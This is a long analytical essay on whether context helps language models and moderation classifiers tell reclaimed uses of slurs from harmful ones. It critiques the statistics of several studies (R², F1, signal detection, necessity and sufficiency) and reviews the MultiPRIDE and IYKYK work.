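Sometimes the text itself shows that the author is a member, as in one template where the writer jokes about a group and calls it "us". Both annotators agreed that the author seemed to be a member in 464 of the posts, and a model that uses context well should find these easier. The best F1 on them was only 0.24, from Mistral with the worked examples. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models can't make good use of such clues.

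Harmful posts were rare in this set, however. All eleven recall figures are multiples of one fifteenth, such as 0.93, 0.73 and 0.40, which implies that only about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. In its best result, Mistral would have caught five harmful posts, missed ten and raised about 21 false alarms, judging about 93% of the posts correctly.

In *Flagged for Being Queer*, an article for the institute where Dorn works, Cohen writes that models were in some cases "right less than 24% of the time", but that figure is an F1 score, not a share of correct answers. The 93% is also a poor summary, since a filter that flagged nothing would have been right 97% of the time. The false alarms are more informative. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 250 of the 449 harmless posts, so it did badly even when the text revealed that the author was a member. LLaMA 2 wrongly flagged about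 210 with the plain prompt and about 70 with the worked examples. Mistral's false alarms fell from about 120 to 21, but it also caught only five of the harmful posts instead of eleven.

The published figures for GPT-3.5 with the worked examples contain an error. A precision of 0.10 with a recall of 0.73 gives an F1 of 0.18, not the 0.23 in the table.

People also find it hard to judge from a short text whether its author belongs to the group. Veloso and colleagues used the same definitions of in-group and out-group for *SLAyiNG*, and volunteers labeled part of the collection. The volunteers' agreement with the main annotator was 0.66 on whether a sentence was harmful but only 0.22 on whether its author was a member, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Dorn and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by using only posts on which both annotators agreed.

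The paper's conclusion states that the models' F1 fell by 19.8% on average even when they were told that the author was a member, but in the paper's results, adding the author's membership changed the in-group F1 by +0.08 for GPT-3.5, −0.01 for LLaMA 2 and zero for Mistral, an average rise of about 0.02. The rarity of harmful posts also helps explain the 19.8% figure.

The 19.8% is probably a difference in F1 between two sets of posts, in percentage points, and not an effect of giving the models any information. Without information about the author, F1 was lower on the 464 revealing posts than on all in-group posts by 0.17 for Detoxify, 0.20 for Perspective API, 0.21 for GPT-3.5, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.21 for Mistral. The average drop is 0.198. A filter that flagged every post would show a similar drop, from 0.27 to 0.06, because harmful posts are much rarer in the smaller set.

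### Less weight on the slur, but not always better judgment

Dorn and colleagues infer from the falling R² that more context "appears to lead the LLM to better understand the surrounding setting" of a slur. But they also blame the models' low accuracy partly on "an inability to leverage relevant social context". GPT-3.5's results come closest to supporting the inference, because its R² fell and its in-group judgments improved with each addition of context. LLaMA 2's results support it only when the prompt contains worked examples.

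Mistral is the clearest counterexample. Its R² also fell with each addition, but its in-group F1 stayed at 0.36 and then dropped to 0.30. A model can rely less on the slur without interpreting the rest of the post any better, and random scores would also have an R² close to zero. R² can also fall when changing the slur still shifts the scores as much as before, if the added context makes the scores vary more for other reasons.

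All three language models were in common use in 2023 and early 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so we can infer little about today's systems from their error rates. The question remains open for later models. Chance and Chang (2026) found in *Policy Over Purpose* that adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use brought some newer systems closer to human judgments and made others worse.

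## Why a falling R² need not mean less reliance on words

Dorn and colleagues took the drop in R² as a sign that context helped the models interpret slurs. But R² is a ratio, and a ratio can fall because its denominator grows. For their regression it is

R² = V_word / (V_word + V_other)

V_word is the variance between the average scores of the eight slurs, so it is large when some slurs get much higher scores than others. V_other is the variance in scores among posts that contain the same slur. It comes from the rest of the sentence, any information about the author, and randomness in the model's output.

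### Four cases

All the numbers in the table are invented. The first row has an R² of 0.20, close to the lowest value that the language models had with the plain prompt, and each later row changes one thing. The last column gives the standard deviation of the slur averages, with harm scored from 0 to 1.

| | V_word | V_other | R² | Spread of slur averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
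| Other differences grow | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| All differences shrink by half | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Every post scores about 0.95 | about 0 | 0.001 | about 0 | about 0 |
| In-group and out-group scores pooled | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

When the other differences grow, R² halves even though replacing one slur with another changes the score as much as before. The model may be responding more to the rest of the post, or its scores may have become more erratic. R² can be arbitrarily low even for a completely correct regression, if the unexplained variance is large enough. The University of Virginia Library's *Is R-squared Useless?* demonstrates this with simulated data, drawing on an argument by the statistician Cosma Shalizi.

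R² can also stay the same when slurs have less effect on scores. If every score moves halfway towards an average of 0.5, scores of 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.35 and 0.65. The effect of each slur halves, but the explained and total variances both fall to a quarter of their old values, so R² stays at 0.20. Whether this is an improvement depends on the decision threshold. The score differences between harmful and harmless posts have also halved, so an operator who adjusts the threshold to match will get the same flags as before.

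The row in which every post scores about 0.95 is the most serious problem for the slur study. Every post in the collection contains a slur, so the regression's predictors can record which slur it is but not whether one is present. A model that flagged any text with a slur, whatever its meaning, would therefore have an R² near zero. *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, a page from an online statistics course, gives a similar example. Age explains a lot of the variance in reading ability among children aged 5, 10 and 15, but very little among children aged 10, 10.2 and 10.4. The slur study has a similarly narrow range because it compares eight slurs only with each other.

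GPT-3.5 with the plain prompt was close to this extreme. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged more than four in five of the in-group posts. To find out how much of that was due to the slurs, someone would have to replace them with neutral words such as "gay", which Dorn and colleagues mention as future work.

Finally, suppose information about the author lowers every in-group score by 0.2 and raises every out-group score by 0.2. If both sets of scores go into one regression, the shift adds 0.04 to V_other, and R² falls to 0.14 although no slur's effect has changed. Dorn and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the two sets, but their count of 15 combinations of model and prompt suggests they ran separate regressions. In that case, a uniform shift within each set would leave R² unchanged.

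### What R² can still tell us

Computing R² takes one regression on scores that the experimenters already have, and it doesn't require neutral versions of the posts. R² also has no units, so they can compute it for human labels and compare. It is informative when the total variance of the scores stays the same, because then it can fall only if V_word falls. Publishing the total variance next to R² would remove much of the ambiguity, since multiplying the two gives V_word.

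Even growth in V_other can be an improvement. If the scores spread out because the model responds more to the rest of the sentence, fewer posts lie close to the decision threshold, so replacing one slur with another changes fewer decisions. The slur then has less influence relative to everything else, which is arguably what Dorn and colleagues meant.

Some of the difference in R² between the models and the annotators may arise because the annotators mostly answered "harmful" or "harmless", while the models gave graded scores. With 15.5% of in-group posts labeled harmful, the labels have a variance of roughly 0.13, so an R² of 0.05 corresponds to a V_word of about 0.0065. A model whose average score for each slur matched the annotators', but whose more cautious scores had a total variance of 0.034, would have an R² of 0.19. Converting the models' scores to yes-or-no flags before running the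 regression would avoid this mismatch.

The regression does show that the choice of slur still had some effect on the scores even when the models had the full context. Dorn and colleagues report that all their R² values were statistically significant. With eight slurs and about 750 posts, random scores would have an average R² of about 0.01.

### Correlation and the effect of changing a word

In ordinary data, R² measures only a correlation. Eisenstein used toy restaurant reviews to show that a word's correlation with the label and the effect of changing that word can each exist without the other. He generated the reviews from a small grammar with adjustable probabilities. A number α, between −1 and 1, sets how often praise goes with pizza and criticism with sushi. Each of those two combinations has probability (1 + α)/4, and each of the other two has probability (1 − α)/4. If α is 0.6, 80%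 of pizza reviews are positive, even though the dish never affects the correct label.

For the other direction, he let half of the positive reviews combine a plain verb with a good adjective ("was delicious") and half combine a negated verb with a bad one ("wasn't disappointing"). Half of the negative reviews say "was disappointing" and half say "wasn't delicious". Each verb and each adjective is equally common in positive and negative reviews, so no single word predicts the label, even though changing any one of them reverses it.

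Even in this tiny grammar, three separate conditions of balance must hold for every word to be uncorrelated with the label. Real language can be unbalanced in far more ways, so nearly every word will correlate with nearly every label.

The slur study has an advantage over ordinary data because it puts every slur in every template. The team removed some disputed posts, which left a small imbalance.

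Averages can still hide effects that cancel out. Suppose a model scores slur A at 0.8 and slur B at 0.2 in half the templates, and does the reverse in the other half. Both slurs average 0.5 and R² is zero, but swapping one slur for the other within a template always changes the score by 0.6. To detect this, an analyst has to compare the scores within each template before averaging.

### Necessity and sufficiency

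Saying that a word matters to a judgment can mean that the judgment would change without the word, or that the word is enough to produce the judgment. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measured the two separately. Let *f* be 1 if the classifier flags a text and 0 if it doesn't, with *w* the word of interest, *w′* a replacement and *r* the rest of the text. Then

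necessity = P( f(w′, r) = 0 | f(w, r) = 1 )

sufficiency = P( f(w, r) = 1 | f(w′, r) = 0 )

Necessity is the chance that replacing the word in a flagged text removes the flag. Sufficiency is the chance that putting the word into an unflagged text gets it flagged. Both are averages over texts similar to the original.

Their example is the word "women" in "I hate women". In a good hate speech classifier, "women" should have fairly high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful.

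To estimate necessity, the team blanked out "women", sometimes together with other words, and had a small language model fill the gaps, producing sentences such as "I hate surprises". Necessity is roughly the share of these sentences that the classifier no longer flags. To estimate sufficiency, the team kept "women", replaced other words, and counted how often the classifier still flagged the sentence. In both calculations, the team weighted sentences according to how many words had changed.

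The team trained the gap-filling model only on neutral text. A model trained on all kinds of comments might complete a sentence about women with a new insult. The classifier would be right to flag that sentence, so the flag would not show whether it was reacting to the word "women".

The team applied the method to six BERT classifiers trained on three datasets, each labelled for either hate speech or abuse in general. They measured sufficiency on openly hateful sentences from HateCheck, a set of test sentences built from hand-written templates. They then counted how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or friendly sentences about the same groups, such as "I love Muslims".

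| Training data and label | "women": sufficiency | False alarms | "Muslims": sufficiency | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

The false alarms rise with sufficiency, with only one clear exception among the twelve pairs. This is good evidence that sufficiency measures what people mean by judging harm by keywords, because it predicted errors on sentences that the team had not used to calculate it. But the test covers only two groups and one older kind of model.

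A word's necessity doesn't reliably indicate its false alarm rate. In the classifier trained on Founta's hate labels, "women" and "Muslims" had similar necessity scores (0.82 and 0.89), but their false alarm rates were 2% and 78%.

Balkır and colleagues expected low necessity to predict a different error, flagging insults that target no protected group, but the evidence for this is weaker. The classifier with the lowest necessity for both words flagged 72% of insults against individuals, and the one with the highest flagged none. But a classifier with a necessity of 0.82 for both words still flagged 61%. Training on abuse labels can also teach a classifier to flag such insults, since abuse doesn't have to target a group.

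A single importance score blurs the distinction. SHAP, a common method of explaining classifiers, gave "Muslims" a similar average importance in two classifiers: 0.39 in the one trained on Founta's abuse labels and 0.37 in the one trained on Davidson's. But their false alarm rates were 78% and 22%. The sufficiency scores did differ, at 0.82 and 0.41.

Measuring sufficiency would also show whether a model flags every text that contains a slur, which R² can't show. An experimenter could add slurs to harmless sentences, count how many more the model flags, and repeat the test with information about the author in the prompt.

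### When the right answer depends on the word

A model shouldn't always ignore a word that it sometimes misuses. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, apply necessity and sufficiency to the correct label, whereas Balkır and colleagues apply them to a classifier's output. A director's name is neither necessary nor sufficient for a film review to be positive, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" doesn't make a review negative by itself, but removing it often changes the correct label, so even a perfect reader has to pay attention to it.

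By this standard, a slur is often more like "not" than like a director's name, because replacing a slur used by an outsider can remove a real insult. An experiment that rewards a model for never reacting to slurs would penalize it for correctly reacting when an outsider uses one.

Joshi and colleagues argue that swapping a word like "not" alone can't show whether a model relies on it too much, because the answer is supposed to change. The experimenter has to keep the word and change the rest of the text instead. The new text introduces new difficulties, and the results depend on which text the experimenter chooses.

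They demonstrated the problem with a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Models often answer "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words. On the HANS test set, the language model RoBERTa was right on 99.9% of high-overlap pairs where the answer was "yes" and 56.2% where it was "no", which looks like heavy reliance on shared words. On high-overlap pairs from MNLI, which RoBERTa had been trained on, the figures were 97.1% and 93.6%. The "no" pairs in HANS often depend on grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the larger gap on HANS.

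The same could happen with slurs. A model that wrongly flags a quoted slur may be reacting to the slur, or it may be bad at recognizing quotations. Testing it on similar quotations that contain a plain insult would help distinguish the two explanations.

Removing a model's information about such a word can also make it less accurate. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about word overlap from RoBERTa's internal representations, its accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs where the answer was "no". Removing information about a meaningless "!!" they had added to the data made little difference. A moderation model that couldn't detect slurs would have an R² near zero, and it would probably miss many of the posts that are harmful because of them.

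### Fewer false alarms without better judgment

A drop in false alarms is as ambiguous as a drop in R², because a model can raise fewer false alarms just by flagging fewer texts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions from uncertain evidence, separates a model's threshold for flagging from its ability to tell harmful texts from harmless ones (its discrimination). The theory places every text on a line according to how harmful it appears to the model, and the model flags everything beyond its threshold. Harmful texts lie further along the line on average, but the two groups overlap.

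If each group follows a bell curve and the curves are equally wide, two error rates are enough to locate both the curves and the threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, present the standard formulas, which include these two:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(FA) ]

H is the hit rate, or recall, and FA is the false positive rate. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. d′ is the distance between the two groups in standard deviations, and is 0 for a model that can't tell them apart. The threshold *c* is measured from the midpoint between the groups, and a higher *c* means the model flags less.

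| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without context | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| With context, higher threshold | 70% | 31% | 1.02 | −0.01 |
| With context, better discrimination | 90% | 31% | 1.78 | −0.39 |

In both invented cases with context, false alarms fall by almost half. With the higher threshold, though, d′ hardly changes, and the model misses 30% of harmful texts instead of 10%. An experimenter who tests only harmless texts can't tell the two cases apart.

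The slur study didn't report d′, but we can estimate it roughly from the study's precision and recall and the share of in-group posts that were harmful (15.5%). Each cell gives d′, then *c*.

| In-group posts | Plain | Author | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.0, −1.4 | 1.3, −0.7 | 1.6, −0.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.7, −0.9 | 0.7, −1.1 | 1.6, 0.0 |
| Mistral | 0.7, 0.0 | 0.8, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.9 |

Rounding in the published figures could shift these values by 0.1 or 0.2, and nobody has checked whether the bell curves fit the data. The broad pattern is still clear. GPT-3.5 raised its threshold and also got better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones, whereas Mistral mainly raised its threshold. R² fell for both, so we can't tell from the drop alone whether a model got better at judging posts or just became more reluctant to flag them.

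*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, a much newer study, suggests that threshold shifts are common. The researchers gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the same requests under eight kinds of standing instruction, each at three levels of detail. The average *c* was 0.30 under instructions that favored refusing and 0.55 under instructions that favored answering, and all 13 models shifted in this direction. More detailed instructions also made models readier to refuse, but had no significant effect on d′.

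The kind of instruction had some effect on d′, which ranged from 2.25 for instructions about evidence to 2.46 for those that favored answering. This difference of 0.21 isn't directly comparable to the difference of 0.25 in *c*, because a change in *c* moves both z(H) and z(FA) by the full amount, while a change in d′ is split between them. The change in discrimination therefore moved each by only about 0.1, less than half as much as the change in threshold did.

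These results may not carry over to other kinds of context. The instructions told the models how to behave but gave them no new facts about the user or the situation. A fact can let a model distinguish two requests that otherwise look the same, so it has more potential to raise d′ than an instruction to be careful. There is also less data on the three most advanced models, which answered only about 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the others.

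### A design that would answer the question

To find out whether context weakens a model's reliance on a word, an experimenter has to vary the word and the context together. Each template needs four scores, for a slur and a neutral name for the same group, each with and without the context *c* (here the added information, not the threshold). The change in the word's effect is

δ = [ f(slur, r, c) − f(neutral, r, c) ] − [ f(slur, r, ∅) − f(neutral, r, ∅) ]

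Statisticians call this an interaction between word and context. In the earlier Python process example, δ is −0.40 when the context weakens the model's reliance on "kill" and zero when it only makes the model more lenient.

The average δ can be zero because the word's effect grows in some templates and shrinks in others, so the experimenter should also report the average absolute gap between the scores for the slur and the neutral word. That average is never exactly zero if a model's scores vary from run to run. Scoring identical prompts twice shows how large a gap chance alone produces.

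The scale also matters, because scores can't go below zero. A model that becomes more lenient may therefore narrow the gap between two scores without treating the word any differently. Suppose a model gives the slur 0.80 and the neutral word 0.30, which are odds of 4 to 1 and 3 to 7. If context divides the odds of harm by eight in both cases, the scores fall to 0.33 and 0.05, and the gap shrinks from 0.50 to 0.28. The ratio of the odds stays the same, so by that measure the word has as much influence as before. A result is more convincing if it holds for both scores and odds.

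The design also needs a control for the added text. A sentence about the author makes the prompt longer and moves the post further from the instructions, and either change might affect the scores. An irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one about the day the author wrote the post, would show how much of the change in scores has nothing to do with the author. The invented scores below show how three models would differ, with the score for the slur first and the neutral word second.

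| Model | No context | Irrelevant sentence | In-group author | Out-group author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the information about the author | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.35, 0.30 | 0.90, 0.30 |
| Reacts to any added sentence | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.50, 0.30 |
| Is more lenient towards in-group authors | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.80, 0.30 | 0.55, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.30 |

All three models give the slur a lower score when the author belongs to the group. Without the comparisons to a neutral word and an irrelevant sentence, all three would seem to use the context correctly.

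The experiment would need only 872 prompts per model, as many as there are posts in the original collection, to combine the slur study's 109 templates with two words and four contexts. Worked examples would need their own conditions, with and without information about the author.

Most of the cost would be human labeling. Annotators would have to judge the neutral versions too, since the correct gap between the slur and the neutral word is not always zero. Their answers would show how wide the gap should be for each kind of author, and could also be used to calculate d′ or AUROC separately for each context.

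## Later tests on slurs: author biographies and community definitions

Dorn and colleagues told their models whether an author belonged to the group a slur refers to. Moderators rarely know this, but they can often read the author's profile. In early 2026, a contest called MultiPRIDE tested whether profiles help software recognize reclaimed slurs. It was part of EVALITA, a regular evaluation of language software for Italian. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports how 19 teams did.

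The organizers gathered 4,983 Twitter and Reddit posts in Italian, Spanish and English that contained slurs or other words for LGBTQ+ people. Five native speakers judged whether each post used the word in a reclaimed way, and the majority view became the label. The share of reclaimed posts ranged from 9% in English to 19% in Italian. The "not reclaimed" label covers neutral posts, such as arguments for trans rights, as well as harmful ones.

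In Task A, the systems received only the text. In Task B, they also received the author's biography, the short self-description on a Twitter profile. The organizers had biographies only for Italian and Spanish. The overview reports 61 runs for Task A and 27 for Task B, where a run is one system's full set of answers.

### Did the biographies help?

The contest scored systems by macro F1, the average of the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for all other posts. A system that never labeled a post "reclaimed" would score between 0.45 and 0.48. The table leaves out the organizers' baseline systems.

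| | Best, text only | Best, with biography | Median, text only | Median, with biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.898 | 0.902 | 0.858 | 0.855 |
| Spanish | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.711 | 0.698 |
| English | 0.642 | – | 0.550 | – |

The best Italian score was slightly higher with biographies than without, but the published figures imply that the winning system in each setting made 44 mistakes on 725 posts. The winner with biographies found seven more posts with reclaimed slurs, but it also wrongly labelled seven more posts as reclaimed.

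The two tasks had different sets of teams, so comparing each system's own scores on the two tasks is fairer. Of the 22 runs submitted to both, 8 scored higher with the biography and 14 scored lower. The largest gain was 0.034 and the largest loss was 0.155. That loss came from a Spanish system that found 64 of the 88 reclaimed posts from the text alone but only 3 with biographies. This looks more like failed training than a misreading of the biographies.

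Some teams blamed the biographies, many of which contain only generic phrases such as "Music lover" or "Madrid". The labels may also be part of the problem. Ferrando and colleagues write that biographies can help annotators, but they don't say whether the annotators saw them. If the annotators didn't, the contest penalized systems that used a biography correctly.

Results on small datasets can also mislead. In *GRUPPETTOZZO at MultiPRIDE*, Traina, Santoro and colleagues used the same design for both tasks but tuned the settings separately. On posts they had set aside for checking, their best Spanish score rose from 0.905 to 0.954 with biographies. On the official test, with biographies, one of their Spanish systems went from 0.729 to 0.730 and the other fell from 0.751 to 0.686. The team had added machine-generated paraphrases to its data. If paraphrases of the same post ended up in both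 the training and the checking data, the scores on the checking data were too high.

Most teams adapted small models of the BERT type. In *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE*, Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez and colleagues instead prompted a general language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, and gave it a database of reclaimed terms and similar cases. Their system won the English contest, although it found only 22 of the 59 reclaimed posts and wrongly labelled 45 others as reclaimed. Adding biographies raised its Italian score from 0.790 to 0.803 and lowered its Spanish score from 0.712 to 0.701.

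The team reports a "14.0% relative improvement" from the Italian biographies. This figure matches the increase in the number of posts the system called reclaimed, from 150 to 171, not any increase in accuracy. Correct "reclaimed" answers rose by 11 and wrong ones by 10, so the biographies mostly made the model more likely to call a post reclaimed.

### When counting words is enough

*MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza) describes the system that came second on Italian text. The system counts words, pairs of neighboring words and short strings of letters, and gives less weight to those that occur in many posts. A logistic regression then combines the weighted counts into a prediction. These counts are the system's only representation of what a sentence means, yet it scored 0.896 and made only two more mistakes than the winner.

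It did well because the Italian labels follow the words closely. In the test set, "forcio", a respelling of an Italian slur for gay men, and its variants appeared only in reclaimed posts. The word "trans" appeared in 5 reclaimed posts and 451 others. The published counts allow a rough calculation of how far words alone can go. A rule that answers "reclaimed" whenever a post contains "forcio" or one of a few similar giveaway words would score about 0.75, assuming few posts contain more than one of them. (This rule has an unfair advantage, because choosing the words required knowing the answers.)

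The way the organizers chose posts may have strengthened the pattern. They searched for slurs and then for words such as "pride" and "rainbow", and they warn that systems may rely on such surface cues. Reclaimed posts in the Italian training data were also shorter, averaging 22.5 words and punctuation marks, compared with 36.8 for the rest.

A high score on the Italian test is therefore no evidence that a system used context. Context also could not have improved scores much on this test. The word-counting system was wrong on 46 of 725 posts, so even perfect use of the biographies could have raised its accuracy by only about six percentage points.

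Adding biographies raised this system's score in one test and lowered it in two others. The score rose from 0.885 to 0.904 when the team repeatedly trained the system on four fifths of its training posts and tested it on the rest. It fell from 0.957 to 0.902 on 218 posts the team had held back, and from 0.896 to 0.883 on the official test.

Crescenzi and colleagues examined 20 mistakes the system made when given only a post's text. In five, the reclaimed slur appeared in an angry or ironic exchange. Five quoted slurs to criticize or mock hate speech, and four made sense only as part of a conversation. A test of such posts would be a much better way to measure the effect of context, although interpreting many of them requires the previous message rather than a biography.

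Words predict the Spanish labels less well, so biographies had more room to help, but they didn't. However, the Spanish labels are less reliable than the Italian ones. Annotator agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.60 for Italian, 0.30 for Spanish and 0.16 for English. The systems' scores ranked the languages in the same order.

### Guessing who belongs to the community

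A biography is only indirect evidence of who is speaking. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, therefore built a system in two stages, the first of which estimates whether the author belongs to the LGBTQ+ community. They had DeepSeek-V3.2, a general language model, guess this from each post and biography, and it answered yes for about 40% of them. They trained one network to reproduce these guesses and another to recognize reclaimed slurs, then combined the two networks' internal numbers:

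h = g ⊙ h_text + (1 − g) ⊙ h_user

h_text comes from the network that recognizes reclaimed slurs, and h_user comes from the one that estimates membership. The weights *g* lie between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The system sets *g* separately for each post, so it can rely mostly on either the text or the author.

The extra stage didn't help. Over five training runs, the system averaged 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single network that received the same posts and biographies. These differences were not statistically significant. The extra stage may not have helped because DeepSeek had seen the post as well as the biography. If it guessed that an author was a member because the post used a slur in a friendly way, the guess added no information beyond what was already in the post.

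The system also classified some openly hostile Italian posts as reclaimed, including one that used slurs for gay people and hoped the coronavirus would clean them out. Tedeschini and Fasulo suggest that signals about a post's author may have overridden the text, or that some slurs were rare in the hostile posts used for training. If the second explanation is right, the system was still relying on keywords, but it took a slur as a sign that a post was friendly, whatever the rest of the post meant.

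Inferring identity also raises an ethical objection. Tedeschini and Fasulo acknowledge the risks to privacy and consent and the risk of stereotyping, and they used DeepSeek's guesses only for training. But the finished system still runs every biography through a network that learned to recognize members of a minority. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance and colleagues reject predicting authors' identities to improve hate speech detection, because it supports surveillance. One interviewee described losing a Facebook Marketplace account because their biography contained the word "trans". Authors could instead state their own membership, but outsiders could falsely claim it too.

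### Definitions and an assumed author

Chance and Chang avoided guessing by telling models to assume the author was a member. They used 300 English posts from the *IYKYK* collection, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (for gay men) and the b-word (for women). They tested four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (Omni-Moderation, ShieldGemma, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard). These systems are newer than those Dorn and colleagues tested, but well behind today's best.

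The plain prompt asked a "content moderation assistant" whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, and why. The longer prompt addressed the model as an expert in sociolinguistics, told it to assume an in-group author and defined both labels. It also defined eight ways of using a slur, such as quotation and sarcasm. Because the longer prompt made all these changes at once, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

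The comparison also favors the longer prompt. The human annotators assumed that the author was a member, but the plain prompt doesn't mention this, so a model that left the author's identity open was scored against answers to a different question. Some of the improvement may come from giving the model the same question as the annotators.

With the longer prompt, F1 for reclaimed posts rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation share an underlying model, so their gains are not independent. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard have fixed output formats, and the experimenters ran them only once. WildGuard, which its developers designed for chatbot requests rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

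The gains in F1 look less impressive when compared with always answering "reclaimed". About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so this strategy would be right that often and have an F1 of 0.74. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation, both with the longer prompt, were right more often.

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the experimenters stated in its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The probability it assigned to a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the b-word, it fell more for derogatory posts (0.05) than for reclaimed ones (0.02). Chance and Chang conclude that ShieldGemma became more lenient overall and no better at telling the two apart. Because the average drop was larger for reclaimed posts, the model may have improved slightly at this, which AUROC could have confirmed or ruled out.

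Chance and Chang also argue that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. The models' explanations were full of words from the longer prompt, such as "camaraderie", "pride" and "low opinion". Terms from the definition of reclaimed use appeared even in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. With the plain prompt, the models more often cited features of the post, such as emoji and hashtags.

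This is weak evidence about how the models decided. A person given definitions would probably repeat their wording too, and saying that a post shows no "camaraderie" is a legitimate way to apply a definition. There is also no common scale for comparing a change in vocabulary with a change in verdicts. The verdicts did change, and F1 changed substantially for some models.

A harder task, naming which of the eight uses a slur had, gives better evidence that definitions can help a model read a post. With definitions, accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.41 for Gemma 2, from 0.23 to 0.30 for Llama 3 and from 0.35 to 0.40 for GPT-4o. It fell from 0.28 to 0.05 for WildChat, which used only three categories in its answers. Llama 3 got better at naming the use but worse at judging whether it was reclaimed.

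### When community members disagree

With both prompts, the models' judgments were far from the human labels. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, is 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was between −0.10 and 0.30 for the three slurs together. It was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every value was negative. They interpret this as a failure that affects Black users most, but another possible explanation lies in the labels themselves.

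In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, annotators from the communities concerned labeled the posts. Six people labeled the n-word posts, six the f-word posts and nine the b-word posts. They barely agreed on whether a slur was reclaimed when they assumed an in-group author. Alpha was −0.03 for the n-word, 0.10 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word.

Combining several people's answers gives a more reliable label than one person's. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how closely the average answers of two similar panels of *k* people would correlate:

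reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

This gives roughly 0 for the n-word, 0.39 for the f-word and 0.71 for the b-word, and the models' results follow the same order. A model can't reliably match labels that a second panel from the same community would not reproduce, so the low kappa for the n-word is poor evidence of how well models understand the word.

Perspective API's scores are better evidence of unequal treatment because they don't depend on these labels. The API gave all 100 n-word posts an identity attack score of at least 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the scores for the b-word posts fell into two clusters.

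Some of the disagreement reflects different experiences. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to gay men. Some of it also arose because the annotators saw posts without the surrounding conversation and received no training. Two people gave opposite labels to a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other as nonsense. More context might have settled that case, but not the question of who may reclaim the f-word.

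Chance and colleagues argue that such disagreement is meaningful and that developers shouldn't treat it as error. If so, it makes little sense to give each post a single correct answer. The annotators also said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first if the author was in-group and then if the author was out-group. From in-group to out-group authors, the share of yes answers rose from 24% to 54% for the n-word, from 29% to 56% for the f-word and from 41% to 56% for the b-word. Researchers could still test whether a model's average score shifts by a similar amount, even if people disagree about individual posts.

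### Comparison with the 2024 experiment

None of these studies put different slurs into the same sentence or calculated R², so they can't confirm or contradict the drop in R² that Dorn and colleagues found. They do support another of the 2024 results, that added context improves some models' judgments but not others'. ShieldGemma was also lenient overall, much as Mistral was in the earlier experiment.

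However, information about the author had different effects in the two tests. In 2024, a plain statement of membership made GPT-3.5 more accurate for both kinds of author, while the MultiPRIDE biographies brought no consistent gain. A biography may not mention membership, and most of the contest's systems were small models that had to learn what a biography implies from about a thousand examples.

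The human judgments differ too. Dorn and colleagues' annotators called 82% of posts harmful when they assumed an out-group author, while the *IYKYK* annotators wanted only about 55% reported. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a written definition that was stricter on outsiders, whereas the *IYKYK* annotators had to decide for themselves what counted as hate speech. The annotators' instructions therefore partly determine how strongly a model should react to the author.

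## Experiments that keep the text fixed and change the context

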